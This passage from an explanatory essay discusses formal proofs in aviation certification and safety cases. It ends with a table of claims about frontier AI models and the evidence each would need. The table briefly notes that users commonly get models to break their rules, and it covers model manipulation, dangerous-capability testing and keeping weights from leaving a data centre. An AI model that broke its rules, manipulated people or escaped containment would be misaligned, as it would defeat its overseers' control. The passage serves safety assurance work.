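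DO-333 doesn't allow proofs to replace every test. Developers still have to run the software on the computer that will fly, a requirement that reflects Regehr's distinction between a physical object and an abstraction.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets requirements for a proof used in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The proof must be sound, the verified model must correspond to the implemented system, and a reader must be able to trace the assumptions.

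Machine learning fits these rules less easily, since a network doesn't have a line of code for each requirement. Cofer (2023) describes how the manufacturer Collins and EASA, the European aviation regulator, examined formal methods as a way to meet certification objectives for machine learning. Their example was a model that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. This is a much smaller task than conversation, and its answer is a number.

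### Claims and evidence

For frontier models, some claims are already within reach, while others need evidence or definitions that nobody has:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Available for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not do this in our tests | Complete records and a reliable judge | Yes, if the judge can recognise the behaviour |
| It did this in fewer than one in 10,000 of last month's conversations | About 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, all clean, and a reliable judge | Yes, with 95% confidence and the same condition |
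| It will be as rare next month | The same, plus reasons to think that neither the users nor the model will change | Partly, and not against a determined attacker |
| It cannot carry out this dangerous task | Determined attempts to make it succeed, and reasons to think they would have worked if it could | Partly; the evidence expires with each stronger model |
| Every delivered output passed this check | A proof about the checker and the delivery software | Yes, if a machine can do the check |
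| Its weights cannot leave the data centre over the network | Proofs about the isolating software, plus inspection of the hardware and every connection | For components; whole sites would need special designs |
| No user can get it to break its rules | A precise version of the rules and a proof covering every conversation | No, and counterexamples are common |
| It will never manipulate anyone | A definition of manipulation that a machine can check, then a proof | No; the definition is missing too |
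| It will never cause a catastrophe | An accurate world model, a safety specification and a proof | No |
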